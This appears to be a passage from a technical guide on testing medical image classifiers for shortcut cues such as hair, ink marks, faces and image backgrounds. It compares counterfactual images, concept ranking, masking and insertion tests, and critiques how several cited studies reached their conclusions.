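Hair was usually associated with the benign version of a pair in dermoscopic images, but sometimes with the malignant version in clinical photographs. As the table shows, no classifier had hair among its ten most frequent differences for both kinds of image. A tester who finds that hair doesn't affect a model on dermoscopic images therefore can't assume the same for clinical photographs.

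Roxana Daneshjou, one of the senior researchers, suggests in Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024) that a training set may have contained many melanomas on hairy skin, which would explain a link between hair and malignant answers. The link between hair and benign answers would require the opposite pattern, as in the invented table of 200 images earlier. Nobody has counted the images with hair in these five classifiers' training sets, and two of the sets are secret.

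One missed melanoma shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of hair. ModelDerm classified the lesion as benign. In the version of the image that it classified as malignant, the lesion was paler, the skin was redder and there was less hair. Together, these changes moved the score across the threshold, but comparing the two images doesn't show how much the hair contributed.

In the clinical photographs, darker background skin was the second most frequent difference overall, and it always accompanied malignant predictions. It was most prominent for the SIIM-ISIC classifier, which was trained only on images of light skin. The generator can't separate skin tone from shadow or camera exposure, so all three belong on the list of possible cues.

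#### Checking one suspect by shifting colours

DeGrave and colleagues wanted to confirm their results by changing one feature at a time. No tool could do that reliably for most of the features, but a program can shift colour exactly. They converted all 20,260 ISIC images to a colour space that separates brightness from tint, shifted the tint by a fixed distance in different directions, and ran the classifiers again.

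As the dermatologists' reading had suggested, DeepDerm scored pinker images as more benign and Scanoma scored them as more malignant. The largest average change across all classifiers and tints was a 0.17 drop in DeepDerm's score. But the dermatologists had noted pinkness most often for SIIM-ISIC, in 42% of its pairs, so how often a difference appears does not reliably show how much it changes the score.

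The shift changed the colour of the lesion along with the skin, so it confirms that the models respond to tint, but not that they respond to the tint of the background skin. It also does not confirm that they respond to hair.

#### What the method can miss

Faces are absent from the audit's leading differences, but this is only weak evidence that the five classifiers ignore them. The generator has to be able to restore the original image from the altered one, so if it turned a face into plain skin, it would then have to redraw the same face. Janizek and colleagues point out that this requirement makes it difficult to change a large part of an image. A generator will tend to find smaller changes that affect the score. The method is also weak on objects that rarely appear in the images, such as stickers, and on patterns that a dermatologist can't see or describe.

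Newer generators solve some of these problems. Lang and colleagues, at Google, use one that varies a single feature at a time. The generator represents each image as a long list of numbers. A program raises and lowers each number in turn, records how much the classifier's answer changes, and keeps the numbers that change it by more than 0.15 in the largest share of images. The researchers then show each of the resulting features to a panel of doctors, engineers and social scientists. The panel found that a model for detecting low haemoglobin from photographs of eyes responded to eye make-up, and that a model for detecting abnormal findings on chest X-rays responded to underexposure.

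The program discards a feature if it raises the model's score on some images and lowers it on others. This removes unrealistic changes, but it could also remove a real cue. Hair, for example, would be discarded if it raised the score on an arm and lowered it on a head.

Diffusion models, the technique behind many current image generators, make the pictures more realistic. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, eye specialists could hardly tell generated retinal images from real ones. Realism makes the differences easier to interpret, but the generator may still have changed something that the classifier doesn't use, so a check like the one with the red dot is still worthwhile.

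### Visual Concept Ranking

Counterfactual images require a new generator for each model. Janizek and colleagues developed Visual Concept Ranking (VCR) to search through thousands of cues that a large multimodal model might respond to, without generating any images. VCR starts with a few hundred unlabelled images and a long list of words, such as the 20,000 most common in English plus some dermatological terms.

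1. **Label the images.** A separate model, OpenCLIP, turns each image and each word into a list of numbers, in such a way that an image and a fitting description get similar lists. The label for image i and word k is the cosine similarity of the two lists:

   Yᵢₖ = (image list · word list) / (length of image list × length of word list)

   An image of a scalp gets a high value for "hair" and a low one for "boat". No person has to label anything.

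2. **Find a direction for each word.** The researchers give the model under test each image with the same prompt. At one layer, they record its activations at the last position of the prompt, which gives a row of numbers aᵢ for each image. Then they look for weights w that predict the labels for word k from the activations, by minimising

   ‖Aw − yₖ‖² + λ‖w‖²

   where A contains all the rows and yₖ all the labels for that word. There are thousands of activations but only hundreds of images, so endless sets of weights would fit perfectly. The second term, which makes this a ridge regression, favours small weights and leaves a single solution. Scaled to length 1, it is the concept direction vₖ.

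3. **Measure the effect of the direction.** For each image, the researchers calculate the gradient of S, the log-probability of "malignant", with respect to the activations. The importance of word k is the average over all N images of the gradient's component in the concept direction:

   ψₖ = (1/N) Σ ∇S(aᵢ) · vₖ

4. **Test for significance.** They repeat the process on random resamples of the images, a procedure called the bootstrap, and test whether the average ψₖ differs from zero. With 20,000 words, a threshold of 5% would let through about 1,000 by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of words, which gives 0.0000025.

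To illustrate step 3, suppose there are only two activations, the gradient is (0.3, −0.4) and the direction for "hair" is (0.6, 0.8). Their dot product is 0.3 × 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.8 = −0.14. Moving the activations 0.1 towards "hair" would therefore lower the log-probability of "malignant" by about 0.014, making the word about 1.4% less likely.

The significance test is weaker than its strict threshold suggests. The resamples all come from the same images, so drawing more of them lowers the p-value without adding evidence. A significant result means that the direction of the effect is stable for these images, but the effect may still be small.

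A VCR run on 328 images from DDI took 60 to 90 seconds on one graphics card, and increasing the number of words from 500 to 20,000 added only about 8 seconds.

#### Why not simply correlate?

An easier way to use concept labels is to look for concepts that correlate with a classifier's output or its errors. Kim, Gadgil and colleagues (2023) do this with their auditing method, MA-MONET, in *Fostering transparent medical image AI via an image-text foundation model*. They trained a model called MONET on 105,550 dermatological images with descriptions from the medical literature. MONET serves the same purpose as OpenCLIP but handles dermatological terms. The method needs only the classifier's output, so it also works on commercial models that run on a company's servers.

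A cue can correlate with a model's scores even if the model doesn't use it. In the 200 invented images, hair appears in 20 of the 100 malignant images and 60 of the 100 benign ones. Suppose a classifier uses only the lesion, and gives every malignant lesion 0.8 and every benign one 0.2. The average score is then 0.35 for images with hair and 0.60 for those without. Hair seems to lower the score by 0.25, but removing it would not change any image's score.

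VCR measures what happens inside the model when the activations change, so in principle it should avoid this error. Janizek and colleagues tested whether it does on artificial images.

#### Validation on artificial shapes

The researchers drew simple pictures with eight pairs of opposite features, such as red and green, square and circle, or left and right. For each pair, they trained copies of OpenFlamingo-4B to answer "positive" or "negative" on 400 images, and varied how strongly the features predicted the answer. They then measured each feature's true effect on 200 new images in which every combination of features was equally common. The true effect is the average probability of "positive" with the feature minus the average without it.

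Over 800 comparisons, the correlation between the VCR score and the true effect was 0.53, so the score accounts for a little over a quarter of the variation in the true effects (0.53² = 0.28). The correlation was above 0.6 for six of the pairs, but there was no significant positive correlation for left/right and top/bottom. If a model responds to where the lesion sits in the frame, VCR will probably miss it, whereas a saliency map could show it.

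The results for two of the six successful pairs look somewhat better than they should, because the researchers chose the words after seeing the scores. They had expected words such as "empty" and "striped" to come up, but these weren't significant, so they used "loops" and "bars" from the top of the list instead. Someone using VCR in practice would also choose words this way.

In this first experiment, plain correlation did slightly better than VCR. The task was easy for correlation because the test images contained no misleading patterns. The second experiment added a misleading feature that appeared in 10% of positive training images and 90% of negative ones, so the model should have learned to treat it as evidence against a positive label. In the audit images, the feature appeared in 80% of positive images and 20% of negative ones.

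| Method | Right sign for the misleading feature, in 60 runs |
|---|---|
| VCR | 92% |
| Correlation only | 18% |

Both methods almost always got the sign right for a reliable feature that kept its meaning. For the misleading feature, the "right" sign was the one the training data should have produced. Some of the models may have learned to ignore that feature, since the reliable one predicted the answer perfectly, and then neither sign would be correct. But this is far from enough to explain the gap between 92% and 18%. Images from a new hospital can easily contain such a reversal.

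#### "Neck", "collar", "teeth" and "hair"

Janizek and colleagues then ran VCR on OpenFlamingo-4B with skin images, using a prompt that included solved examples. The words that most lowered the log-probability of "malignant" included "neck", "collar", "teeth" and "hair".

None of these is a sensible sign of a benign lesion, so the researchers looked at the images that scored highest for each word. The top images for "neck", "collar" and "teeth" showed patients' faces and necks. DDI has no full faces, which may be why the words refer to parts. The top images for "hair" showed scalps rather than hairy skin in general.

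That difference affects the next step, because someone who took the label literally would draw a few hairs on a picture of a forearm and, if the score didn't change, conclude that VCR's finding was a false positive.

In a related model, OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct, "tattoo" and "purpura/petechiae" (small bleeds under the skin) raised the log-probability of "malignant". The top images for both showed blue or purple ink, which doctors use to mark a lesion for biopsy. On chest X-rays, "wiring" referred to pacemaker wires and heart monitor leads. OpenCLIP can select only words on the list, and it selects those that best fit the images, whatever the images have in common. Some of the words have no clear explanation. When the researchers asked a larger model to tell fish from golf balls, the 25 leading words for fish included "carp" and "freshwater" but also "syndicate" and "marrow".

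The background cues that a test flags also depend on the prompt. At least one of the two ink concepts was significant for dark skin whether or not the prompt included solved examples, but for light skin only when it didn't. An audit should therefore use the exact prompt that doctors or patients will use.

VCR requires access to a model's internal calculations, which rules out most commercial models. Janizek and colleagues therefore looked for a stand-in for GPT-4o, which earlier work had found did better on dark skin and worse on light skin when given solved examples. They chose OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct because it showed a similar pattern. The two models may behave alike for different reasons, so any cue suspected of swaying the stand-in has to be tested again on GPT-4o.

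A more basic doubt is that VCR relies on the assumption that a single direction in the activations represents a concept such as "hair". DeGrave decided against an older method of this type partly because of concerns about that assumption. The shape experiments suggest that it works well enough for colours and outlines, but it may not hold for something as complicated as a scalp.

### Choosing a method

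The choice depends mostly on what the tester has access to.

| Access | Method | What it tends to miss or get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The training data | Ranking its attributes by risk | Cues that are in the data but that the model never learned to use |
| Only the model's answers | Correlation with concepts (MA-MONET) | Cues that merely accompany something the model uses |
| The network, and a suspicion about a small object or a position | Saliency maps | Cues spread over the image |
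| The network, about a thousand similar images or more, and dermatologists' time | Counterfactual images | Whole backgrounds and rare objects |
| A large multimodal model's internals and a few hundred images | VCR | Position in the image |

A tool called G-AUDIT covers the first row. According to ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI*, it ranks a dataset's attributes by their risk of biasing a model, and in tests it found differences in imaging equipment and data collection. It can identify these risks before anyone trains a model.

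VCR is the best choice for faces and scalps if the model's internals are available, because the cue covers most of the image. For stray hairs and a conventional classifier, counterfactual images are better because they show the hairs themselves, and a dermatologist can say whether there are more or fewer. If only the model's answers are available, correlation can still identify candidate cues, but many are likely to be false.

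A cue that no method has found may still matter. Adding the obvious candidates by hand, such as ink, rulers and faces, takes little effort.

All of these methods produce hypotheses, as Lang and colleagues say of their generator and Janizek and colleagues say of VCR. To confirm that a model responds to a suspected cue, a tester has to change the cue in the image, leave the lesion as it is and measure the model's score. Janizek and colleagues went on to add faces, scalps and ink to generated images of skin, and the model's output moved in the predicted direction each time.

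A useful hypothesis specifies the model, the prompt, the type of image, the cue and the direction of the effect. "The model is biased by hair" is too vague to test. A testable version is "With solved examples in the prompt, OpenFlamingo-4B gives 'malignant' a lower probability when a lesion is on a scalp than when the same lesion is on plain skin." From this, a tester knows which images to make and which result would prove the hypothesis wrong.

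## Testing by removing the lesion or the background

Before testing any single cue, a tester can measure how much the background as a whole affects a model. Hiding the lesion shows how well the model can diagnose from the background alone, while hiding the background shows how much worse it performs without it.

The two tests can give very different results. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (2026) applied both to brain scans with four possible labels, where guessing would be right 25% of the time. Networks trained on whole scans lost only 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points of accuracy when the background was removed. Yet a simple classifier, using features from networks that had not been further trained on the scans, correctly labelled 84.1% to 88.5% of images showing only the background. The background contained plenty of information about the label, but the trained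 networks hardly needed it. Some of that information may have come from the shape of the hole where the brain had been, a problem that affects skin images too.

### Retraining the model or only testing it

A tester can give altered images to the existing model or train a new model on them. The choice changes the question.

| | Test the existing model | Train a new model |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the lesion | Can this model still tell malignant from benign by the background? | How much does the background in this collection reveal about the diagnosis? |
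| Hide the background | How much worse is this model without the background? | How well can a model do with the lesion alone? |

Only the middle column is about the model that a clinic would use. Suppose that model relies heavily on hair. A new model trained without background would have to learn more from the lesion, and might reach the same AUC. A tester who saw no drop in AUC could wrongly conclude that the first model ignored hair.

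The existing model was never trained on photographs with a part blacked out, so its answer may reflect the strangeness of the image more than the loss of information. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) gives the usual argument for retraining the model on images with missing parts. Models work best when test images resemble training images, so the retrained model gives a fairer measure of what the missing parts contained. But retraining is expensive, and outsiders can't retrain a commercial model such as GPT-4o.

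Comparing two equally strange masks is a partial solution. *Predicting 1, 2 and 3 year emergent referable diabetic retinopathy and maculopathy* gradually covered different parts of the retinal images given to a trained model. Covering the view of the macula, the centre of sharp vision, lowered the AUC, while covering the view nearer the nose had little effect. The strangeness of the masked images alone would not easily explain that difference.

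Since the AUC doesn't register a shift that affects every lesion equally, the tester should also record the average change in the malignancy score.

### What to put in the gap

Black is the simplest filling, but it leaves a hard edge and a dark patch that could look like part of a lesion. A neutral colour, such as the average colour of the training images, is less extreme. Bissoto and colleagues averaged all the training images pixel by pixel and replaced each background pixel with the pixel at the same position in the average image. They used the same average for the test images, so that nothing from the test set affected the filling.

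Another option is to replace the background with one from a different image, chosen regardless of its label. The image then still has a background, but that background is no longer related to the diagnosis. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) includes both this method and the neutral colour.

Cropping an image to the lesion removes the background without leaving a gap to fill. However, a network resizes every image to the same number of pixels, so a cropped lesion appears larger and in more detail. If the result improves, the tester can't tell whether the missing background or the extra detail was responsible.

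### Hiding the lesion

In 2019, Bissoto, Fornaciali, Valle and Avila trained networks on dermoscopic images from which they had removed more and more of what a doctor would use (*(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*). They first blacked out the lesion along its outline, which removes its colours and internal patterns but keeps its shape. Next they covered it with a black box, which hides its shape but still shows its rough size. Finally, they made every box at least 250 by 250 pixels in images of 299 by 299 pixels. A box of that minimum size covers about 70% of the image, or somewhat less if the lesion is off-centre and part of the box falls outside the frame.

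They trained new networks for each version, using ten random splits of 2,594 ISIC images. A year later, Bissoto, Valle and Avila repeated the experiment with the average image as the background. These are the mean AUCs from both studies:

| What replaces or shows the lesion | Original background | Average background |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing hidden | 0.863 | 0.815 |
| Black silhouette | 0.773 | 0.727 |
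| Black box | 0.771 | 0.670 |
| Black box over about 70% of the image | 0.711 | 0.598 |

With the largest box, the AUC was still 0.711. As a check, the researchers trained a network on blank images, and it scored 0.50, which is chance. They note that 157 German dermatologists reached only 0.67 on a set of 100 ISIC images. That comparison favors the network, because the dermatologists judged different images and the network had trained on images from the same source as its test images.

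The result carried over to another collection. Networks trained on ISIC images with the largest box reached 0.715 on the Interactive Atlas. The 2019 study also gave networks maps of the structures that dermatologists look for inside a lesion, and these networks did worse than those given only the skin around a hidden lesion.

#### What the mask gives away

The right-hand column of the table is a check on the left-hand one. In its last three rows, the network receives neither the lesion nor its real background, only a black shape on the same average picture. Apart from small errors in the outlines, the images differ only in the size, shape and position of that black area. If the mask carried no useful information, the AUC would be 0.5, but it was 0.727 for the silhouette and 0.670 for the box.

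So some of the information that seemed to come from the background came from the mask. With the largest box, the AUC was 0.211 above chance with the original background and 0.098 above chance without it. AUCs aren't additive, but this suggests that the mask could account for nearly half of the effect. Bissoto and colleagues checked which images their networks treated as similar, and found that the lesion's size and position mattered much more once a box hid it. Doctors also use the size of a lesion, but the scale of these images varies, so size in pixels is an unreliable guide to actual size.

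*Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) uses the term "class information leakage" for the same problem, in which a retrained model learns to predict the label from the mask. Retraining makes masked images more like the data the model was trained on, but it also lets the model learn which mask shapes go with which labels.

The outline of a mask can leak information even when the model is not retrained. In *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022), blacking out sunglasses or obelisks lowered accuracy much less than using a masking method that reduced the influence of the outline, because these objects are recognisable from their shape.

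The tester can limit the leak by using the same mask in every image, as long as it is large enough to cover the largest lesion, or by filling the hole with the same material as its surroundings. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) does something similar with artificial images, replacing the hidden object with an average background to avoid leaving a cut-out in its shape. If neither is possible, the tester can measure the leak by training a network on the masks alone and comparing its AUC with that of the lesion-hiding test.

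#### Looking for the cause

The table still suggests that the background contains information about the diagnosis, even after allowing for the mask. The source of this information is unclear. None of the seven hand-marked artifacts, including hair, correlates strongly with malignancy, so the networks may be combining weak cues, using differences in equipment that people can't see, or both.

Bissoto and colleagues also trained a separate network to detect each artifact. The hair network had an AUC of 0.940 on intact images and still reached 0.793 when a box hid 90% of the pixels. So a tester can't assume that a large mask removes hair as a cue, because a narrow strip at the edge of the image may be enough to detect it.

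### Hiding the background

When Bissoto and colleagues replaced only the background, the AUC fell from 0.863 to 0.815. The drop could come from losing shortcuts or from losing useful medical information, such as sun damage in the skin around the lesion. Testing on images from another source can help tell these apart, since a shortcut is less likely to work there.

*Reducing the Impact of Confounding Factors on Skin Cancer Classification* (2021) made that comparison by training networks to tell moles from melanomas, with and without the background, and testing them on 200 images from the training source and 488 from elsewhere. The table gives balanced accuracy, averaged over five training runs.

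| Training images | Test images | Background visible | Background hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAM10000 | Same source | 89.4% | 87.6% |
| HAM10000 | Other sources | 57.6% | 69.9% |
| ISIC 2017 | Same source | 80.0% | 77.1% |
| ISIC 2017 | Other sources | 77.6% | 78.2% |

The background helped a little on images from the training source. On images from other sources, it did not help overall, and it made the networks trained on HAM10000 perform much worse. We would expect this pattern if the networks were using the background as a shortcut.

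Most of the harm came from one Portuguese hospital's images, many of which have black corners. When the researchers cropped the corners off and retested the HAM10000 networks, specificity rose from 31% to 66%, while sensitivity fell from 96% to 94%. The networks had probably learned to treat black corners as a sign of melanoma, although cropping also changed the resolution and may have cut off parts of some lesions.

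On images from two German hospitals, hiding the background lowered balanced accuracy from 75.7% to 71.1% for the HAM10000 networks and from 74.6% to 68.7% for the ISIC networks. The researchers suspect that their program outlined these lesions poorly, but they had no hand-drawn outlines to check against.

A dermatologist had outlined the lesions in the Portuguese images, and using those outlines instead of the program's lowered the ISIC networks' balanced accuracy from 86.4% to 76.1%. The networks had trained on the program's outlines, so they may have adapted to its way of drawing them. If so, changing the outline can alter the result of a background-hiding test even when the lesion and the network stay the same.

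#### How much skin to leave

Nunnari, Ezema and Sonntag, in *Crop it, but not too much*, compared nine ways of masking and cropping. They retrained a network for each on 7,818 ISIC images of moles and melanomas, and repeated this for ten splits of the data. Six of the nine are enough to show the pattern:

| Version of the image | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.752 | 0.926 | 0.944 |
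| Outer 30% blacked out | 0.768 | 0.920 | 0.940 |
| Everything but the lesion blacked out | 0.762 | 0.905 | 0.936 |
| Cropped to the lesion | 0.801 | 0.947 | 0.961 |
| Cropped, remaining skin blacked out | 0.757 | 0.845 | 0.915 |
| The same, with a mask 1.1 times as large | 0.729 | 0.911 | 0.921 |

Cropping improved the results, probably because the lesion then filled most of the frame. The cropped sets also leave out 173 images in which the program detected only a very small lesion.

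Blacking out the last bits of skin in the cropped images nearly tripled the share of moles that the network misclassified as melanoma, from 5.3% to 15.5%. Enlarging the mask slightly lowered that share to 8.9%. The network may need the border between lesion and skin, which a tight mask can cut into. Nunnari and colleagues instead suspect that a network needs some healthy skin to "justify" calling a lesion benign, because their heatmaps highlighted the lesion in melanomas but the surrounding skin in moles. In either case, a drop in performance after tight masking is weak evidence of a shortcut, and it's safer to leave a narrow margin of skin.

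Blacking out the outer 30% made no significant difference. This result is compatible with the high AUCs that Bissoto and colleagues got from the edges of images, although Nunnari and colleagues found the two hard to reconcile. The edges can contain information about the diagnosis that a network doesn't need when it can see the lesion. Since Nunnari and colleagues retrained their networks, their result doesn't show that a network trained on intact images ignores the edges.

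The result also changed between versions of the study. The earlier version, *The effects of masking in melanoma image classification with CNNs* by Nunnari, Ezema and Sonntag, found that the same mask lowered accuracy from 0.909 to 0.882. In the later version, accuracy fell only from 0.902 to 0.898. A difference of two or three percentage points between masking conditions may not reappear when the experiment is repeated.

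### Ears and eyes

Photographs of other organs are easier to mask when the important part is always in roughly the same place. In *Towards reliable use of artificial intelligence to classify otitis media*, Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026) covered the eardrum with a black ellipse in three public collections of ear photographs, then trained four kinds of network on each collection to tell normal from abnormal ears. The largest ellipse was as wide and as high as the image and hid about 79% of it. The ellipse had the same proportions in every image, so its outline carried no information about the eardrum.

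| Collection | AUC, intact images | AUC, eardrum hidden | AUC, eardrum hidden, tested on the other collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | 0.97–1.00 | 0.93–0.97 | 0.45–0.76 |
| Ohio | 0.99–1.00 | 0.91–0.95 | 0.33–0.54 |
| Türkiye | 0.84–0.88 | 0.45–0.59 | 0.28–0.66 |

Networks could do almost as well on the Chilean and Ohio collections without the eardrum, and what they learned mostly failed on other collections. In the Turkish collection, hiding the eardrum lowered the AUC to about chance, so the edges of its images reveal little about the diagnosis. Yet a tester who saw only the intact images would have chosen the Chilean or Ohio networks.

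Earwax could legitimately explain part of the Chile result. It appears in a third of the abnormal images there and can be visible in the ear canal when the eardrum is covered. It can't explain the Ohio result, because all the abnormal ears there had fluid behind the eardrum. Xu and colleagues found that the Ohio photographs came in different styles. All 117 images in one style were normal, while most of the 90 in another showed fluid.

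Near-duplicates made the Chilean result look worse than it was. About half of the test images had an almost identical copy in the training set, so a network could recognise the ear canal and recall the label. When an ellipse nine tenths as wide and high as the image hid part of it, the AUC was on average 0.26 lower for test images without such a copy, compared with 0.08 lower when the images were intact. The exact sizes of these differences are doubtful, because the AUCs for the two groups are too low to be consistent with the AUC for the whole test set. Still, anyone who runs a lesion-hiding test should first make sure that no patient appears in both the training and the test images.

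In *Detecting hidden signs of diabetes in external eye photographs*, Babenko, Mitani and colleagues (2020) used a model to predict diabetic eye disease and poor blood sugar control from photographs of the front of the eye. They trained and tested new versions that saw either a circle in the centre of the image or a ring around the edge, and always compared a circle and a ring with the same number of visible pixels. As a positive control, they included cataract, which clouds the lens in the middle of the eye, so the centre should matter more than the edge if the test works. The centre did matter more for cataract and for every other prediction, so eyelids and other surroundings were not the main source of information.

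The position of a mask can matter much more than its size. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Predicting Systemic Parameters and Diseases From Ophthalmic Imaging* reports that Mitani and colleagues could cover about 80% of a retinal photograph from the top and bottom before a model became worse at detecting anaemia, but that a stripe across the middle had an effect when it covered only 10%.

### Removing hair

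Hair can hide part of the lesion, and a model may also have learned to treat it as a sign that the lesion is benign or malignant. Hiding the background doesn't remove the strands that lie across the lesion, so hair needs a separate test.

Hair-removal programs detect thin dark lines and fill them in from the neighbouring pixels. Bansal and Sundaramurthy (2023), in *Integrated convolutional neural network for skin cancer classification*, tested one on HAM10000 images with little or no hair. They pasted on strands from hairier images, then removed them, and trained five networks on each version. DenseNet121's validation accuracy was 89.7% on the original images, 87.1% with the added hair and 89.2% after its removal. ResNet50 did better after removal (88.5%) than on the originals (87.6%), so a difference of about one point may be noise.

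The added hair wasn't linked to the diagnosis in this design, so the test mainly measures how much hair interferes with classification. It doesn't show whether a network trained on ordinary images has learned to use hair as a cue.

To see how the two effects differ, suppose that hiding part of the lesion shrinks the log-odds of the score by 30%, and that a model which treats hair as a sign that a lesion is benign subtracts 0.5 from the log-odds.

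| | Malignant lesion | Benign lesion |
|---|---|---|
| No hair | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Hair only hides the lesion | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Hair only acts as a benign sign | 0.71 | 0.13 |

The two effects look almost the same on the malignant lesion but differ on the benign one. Hiding the lesion moves both scores towards the middle, while the cue moves both in the same direction. A test on melanomas alone would miss this difference. With a real model, the middle is whatever score it gives when little of the lesion is visible, which may not be 0.5.

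The location of the hair provides a second check. If a tester removes only the strands beside the lesion, the lesion looks exactly as before, so a change in the score can't come from uncovering it. For strands across the lesion, the tester can make two copies of a hairless image, then add real hairs to one and skin-coloured lines of the same width and position to the other. Both copies hide the same pixels, so any difference between their scores comes from the appearance of the lines, and skin-coloured lines look much less like hair.

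The hair-removal program can also change the score through side effects. Some programs mistake fine dark structures in a lesion for hair and erase them. The one that Bansal and Sundaramurthy used also blurs the whole image slightly. Running the program on hairless images shows how much these side effects change the score, and only a clearly larger change is evidence that hair affected it.

These methods all work for scattered hairs. On a scalp, hair may cover all the skin around the lesion, so a program that copies neighbouring pixels would have no bare skin to copy.

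## Testing by adding a face or a scalp

In an insertion test, a tester shows the model plain skin, then skin with a scalp or a face around it, and compares the scores. Janizek and colleagues ran three of these tests after their concept-ranking method (VCR) flagged faces, scalps and ink marks.

### Solved examples and skin tone

The work began with *BiasICL* (Xu, Janizek and colleagues, 2025), which asked three commercial models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) whether the lesions in photographs from DDI were malignant. It used 415 images of the lightest and darkest skin types. Of these, 104 were test images, 52 from each group, and a quarter of them showed cancer. The other 311 were available as labelled examples to include in the prompt.

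The more malignant examples a prompt contained, the more often the models answered "malignant". They also learned separate rates for light and dark skin. When the researchers kept the number of examples constant but made cancer more common in one group's examples, the models' average predictions for the two groups moved apart by up to 30 percentage points. On chest X-rays, where the groups were men and women, the largest gap was about 10 points. The researchers suspect that a model has to recognise a group before it can learn the group's rate. The models identified skin type accurately but were much worse at telling a patient's sex from an X-ray.

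Adding examples changed how GPT-4o treated light and dark skin even when cancer was equally common in both groups' examples. Without examples, it called lesions malignant at about the same rate on light and dark skin. With examples, the rate was about 10 percentage points higher on dark skin, or roughly five of the 52 test images. GPT-4o's F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of flagged lesions that are malignant, rose for dark skin and fell for light skin. This happened whether the examples showed only dark skin, only light skin or both. Gemini had a gap of about 20 percentage points without examples and a slightly smaller one with them. The researchers excluded Claude because it refused to answer too often.

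Xu and colleagues could not find the cause and recommended further work on open models, whose weights researchers can inspect. Janizek and colleagues continued this work with OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct, which they used as a stand-in for GPT-4o.

### Ink dots

VCR had linked ink to "malignant" in this model, except on light skin when the prompt contained solved examples. To check this, the researchers had Google's Gemini-3 generate close-ups of light and dark skin in the style of a dermatology textbook. A short program then drew four dark purple dots at random places on each image. The researchers measured how much the dots changed the average log-probability of "malignant".

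The results matched the prediction. The dots had an effect on dark skin with both kinds of prompt, but on light skin only when the prompt had no solved examples. Visibility is unlikely to explain the difference, because the dots were the same colour on both skin types and so stood out less on dark skin.

Since the researchers drew the dots on the same generated skin used for comparison, little except the dots could have changed the score. But the generated skin had no lesions, and the model may have responded to a dark purple disc as if it were one. Testing brown or green dots of the same size would help show whether the model was responding to ink or to any dark spot. The size of the dots could matter too. Each had a radius of 30 pixels, so four would cover about 1% of a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel image but 23% of a 224 by 224 pixel image. The study gives 224 by 224 as the final resolution, but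 doesn't give the size of the images when the program added the dots.

The claim that solved examples removed the effect for light skin but not for dark skin also needs a direct comparison of the two skin types. Suppose the dots raised the log-probability by 0.10 on dark skin and 0.05 on light skin, each with a standard error of 0.04. Only the first effect would be statistically significant, but the difference between them would be 0.05 with a standard error of about 0.06, so the effect might be the same for both skin types. Janizek and colleagues calculated standard errors for each effect but do not describe a test of the difference.

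### Faces and scalps

For faces and scalps, the researchers switched to OpenFlamingo-4B and used light skin only.

| | Ink dots | Faces and scalps |
|---|---|---|
| Model | OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct | OpenFlamingo-4B |
| Skin types | I–II and V–VI | I–II |
| Solved examples in the prompt | With and without | With |
| Comparison | The same skin with and without dots | Plain skin against a face or scalp |
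| Log-probability of "malignant" | Higher, except on light skin with examples | Lower |

The prompt began with two text-only sentences, one calling the lesion benign and the other calling it malignant. Sixteen photographs from DDI followed in random order, each with a sentence giving the correct diagnosis. Four showed malignant lesions and twelve showed benign ones, balanced between light and dark skin. The test image came last, with a sentence that stopped just before the diagnosis.

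Each test image went through the model in ten slightly different versions. A program rotated the image by up to 15 degrees, shifted it by up to a tenth of its width or height, cropped it a little and resized it to 224 by 224 pixels. The researchers then compared the average log-probability of "malignant" between the two sets of images with a t-test:

t = (average with scalp − average with plain skin) / (s × √(2/n))

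Here s is the pooled standard deviation and n is the number of values in each set. With an average difference of −0.3, a standard deviation of 0.6 and 50 values per set, t would be −2.5 and the p-value about 0.01. The formula assumes independent values, so counting the ten versions of an image separately would make the p-value too small.

The log-probability of "malignant" was significantly lower with either a face or a scalp than with plain skin. The text of the study doesn't give the size of these differences or the number of generated images. A difference of −0.3 would make the word 26% less likely and one of −0.03 would make it 3% less likely, but with enough images either could be statistically significant. A clinic therefore can't tell from the reported significance whether the effect is large enough to change a decision.

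### Images without lesions

In their discussion, Janizek and colleagues write that lesions on faces and scalps received lower malignancy predictions than "identical lesions" on plain skin. They warn that such a bias could lead to missed diagnoses. But their appendix describes the generated skin as containing no lesions, and it mentions no step in which anyone added them. (It does once refer to "lesion patches".)

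If the appendix is right, the model had to complete the words "this lesion is" for images that showed no lesion. None of the images showed a cancer, so the lower scores on faces were more accurate.

The effect of a real lesion on the result depends on how the model combines the lesion with its surroundings. In this invented example, a face lowers the log-odds of the malignancy score by 0.4, either in every image or only in those where the model detects no lesion.

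| | Plain skin | Face always lowers the score | Face matters only without a lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lesion | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Borderline lesion | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Obvious melanoma | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.90 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the patient with the borderline lesion would lose their referral in the middle column but not in the last. The experiment covers only the first row, where the two possibilities look the same.

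VCR offers some support for the middle column. The researchers ran it on real DDI photographs, which do show lesions, and the concepts linked to faces and scalps lowered the log-probability of "malignant" there too. However, VCR doesn't show how a face in the photograph affects a particular melanoma's score.

### Other differences between the images

The main text and the appendix differ on how the face images were made. According to the main text, the researchers compared plain skin with another set of generated images of faces and necks, but the appendix describes pasting the skin patches onto face images chosen to match their skin tone.

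If Gemini-3 generated each face as a whole, the two sets differ in everything the generator changed, including light, sharpness and skin texture. If the researchers pasted patches onto faces, the skin in the patch could be identical in both sets, but only the face images would have a visible join. The model might respond to the join, or to the unusual square of bare skin on a cheek. The appendix describes the scalp images as pasted too, so the same doubt applies to them.

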